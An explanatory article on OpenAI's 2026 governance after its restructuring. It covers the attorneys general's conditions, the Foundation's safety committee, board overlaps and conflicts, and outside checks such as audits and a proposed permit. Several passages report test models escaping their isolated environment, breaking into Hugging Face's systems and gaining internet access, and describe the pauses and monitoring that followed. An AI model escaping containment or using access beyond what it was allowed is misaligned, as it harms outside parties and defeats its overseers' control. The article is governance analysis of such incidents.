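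OpenAI had proposed a different plan in December 2024, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware rejected it. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who opposed the restructuring, explains the dispute in *OpenAI*, a November 2025 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He says the public still suffered a "poignant loss" because the nonprofit gave up exclusive control over AGI, but he credits the attorneys general with winning major concessions.

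There were 20 of these concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September. Whitmer is one of the review's five signatories, so it and the podcast represent the same side of the dispute. The most important conditions were as follows:

| Condition | What was known in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them | In force |
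| On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission | In the corporation's charter, but the campaigners doubt that OpenAI always follows it |
| The Foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release | The committee had formally requested two delays |
| The corporation gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | No sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation |
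| Within a year, a second director sits only on the Foundation's board | Not yet met when the campaigners wrote |
| The corporation reports publicly each year on its progress towards the mission | First report still to come |

Control of OpenAI is now easier to describe, since a foundation controls a corporation through its shares, but the company may have become harder to govern. In 2023 the directors owed their duty to the mission in everything they did. The corporation's directors must now weigh shareholders' interests in most decisions but ignore them in decisions about safety and security. OpenAI has not said publicly how it distinguishes the two. Directors choosing between launching a profitable model now and testing it for another month would first have to decide whether the choice was about safety and security.

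The safety committee is the clearest improvement since Hurd's time. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits only on the Foundation's board but may observe the corporation's board meetings. In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, he testified that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model's release, that other releases had slipped while it waited for information, and that nobody had pushed back. In 2022, by contrast, Toner had to ask for paperwork to find out which GPT-4 features had passed a safety review.

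But the committee's members are all part-time, and they still depend on OpenAI for information. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures.

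Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The campaigners take this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't see the Foundation as an overseer. They may be reading too much into his answer, because the lawyer had asked whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers. But "grantmaking organization" was an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee can stop a release.

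### How many people decide now?

At the start of 2026 the Foundation had eight directors:

- Bret Taylor, the chairman;
- Sam Altman;
- Adam D'Angelo, the only one of the four who fired Altman still on the board;
- Zico Kolter;
- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation;
- Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency;
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor;
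- Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive.

All except Kolter were also directors of the corporation. In July, David Vélez, who runs the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, joined both boards.

The Chinese news report *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (凤凰网, 2026) says that Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, announced in September that he was joining the Foundation's board. He warned that most people might die if companies built superintelligence without better alignment. If he stays off the corporation's board, he appears to meet the condition for a second director who serves only the Foundation.

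If nobody else has joined or left, the Foundation now has eleven directors and the corporation has nine. A simple majority would be six of the Foundation's directors and five of the corporation's, not many more than the four people Hurd worried about. Firing Altman today might take more than a simple majority, because that rule seems to have lasted only until October 2025.

Having two boards adds little protection while almost the same people sit on both. If the corporation's directors made a reckless decision, the Foundation could replace them, but nine of its eleven directors would be voting on their own removal. Not For Private Gain argues that most of the directors have business interests that could affect their judgement, and points out that Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

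Christiano has a different conflict. He heads the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government, and 凤凰网 reports that he will keep that job. The center is part of NIST, the agency Hurd wants to issue permits. If Hurd's proposal became law and Christiano held both positions, NIST would rule on OpenAI's models while one of its officials helped oversee the company.

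### Who can check OpenAI from outside?

The two attorneys general have the most direct influence over OpenAI's structure. The Foundation must give them 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the corporation's control or mission, and OpenAI's leaders must meet with them regularly. These requirements give public officials some of the oversight Hurd called for, but the attorneys general do not license individual models.

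The trial of Musk's lawsuit ended with a verdict in May 2026, and OpenAI's new structure was still in place in September. The trial revealed information that OpenAI had not volunteered, including Kolter's account of the two delays. Lawsuits are an unpredictable source of such information because someone must have the money and a reason to sue.

OpenAI may soon face more regular checks. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know the standards. The commitments are voluntary. An auditor could tell OpenAI that its controls were poor, but OpenAI would not need the auditor's approval to release a model, whereas under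 Hurd's proposal it would need the government's.

Hurd's permit would not have covered the research model that gained limited internet access in September 2026, because OpenAI had not released the model. The company responded by pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It had already slowed its training in August after the earlier escape, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every internal use of its models that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

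Under the permit, NIST could have asked about the incident only when OpenAI later applied to release the model. The prospect of such questions would give companies a reason to be careful during research, but the questions would come too late for anyone the model had already harmed. To cover such cases, Hurd would have to extend the permit to some training and testing, which would make it harder to keep the process as quick as he wants.

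California's AI safety law may have a similar gap. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with that law and can face penalties for violating the framework, but Not For Private Gain says the framework mostly covers models that OpenAI has deployed outside the company. The Foundation's safety committee has a wider remit that includes how OpenAI develops its models, so on paper its part-time directors can intervene earlier than the government could under Hurd's permit.
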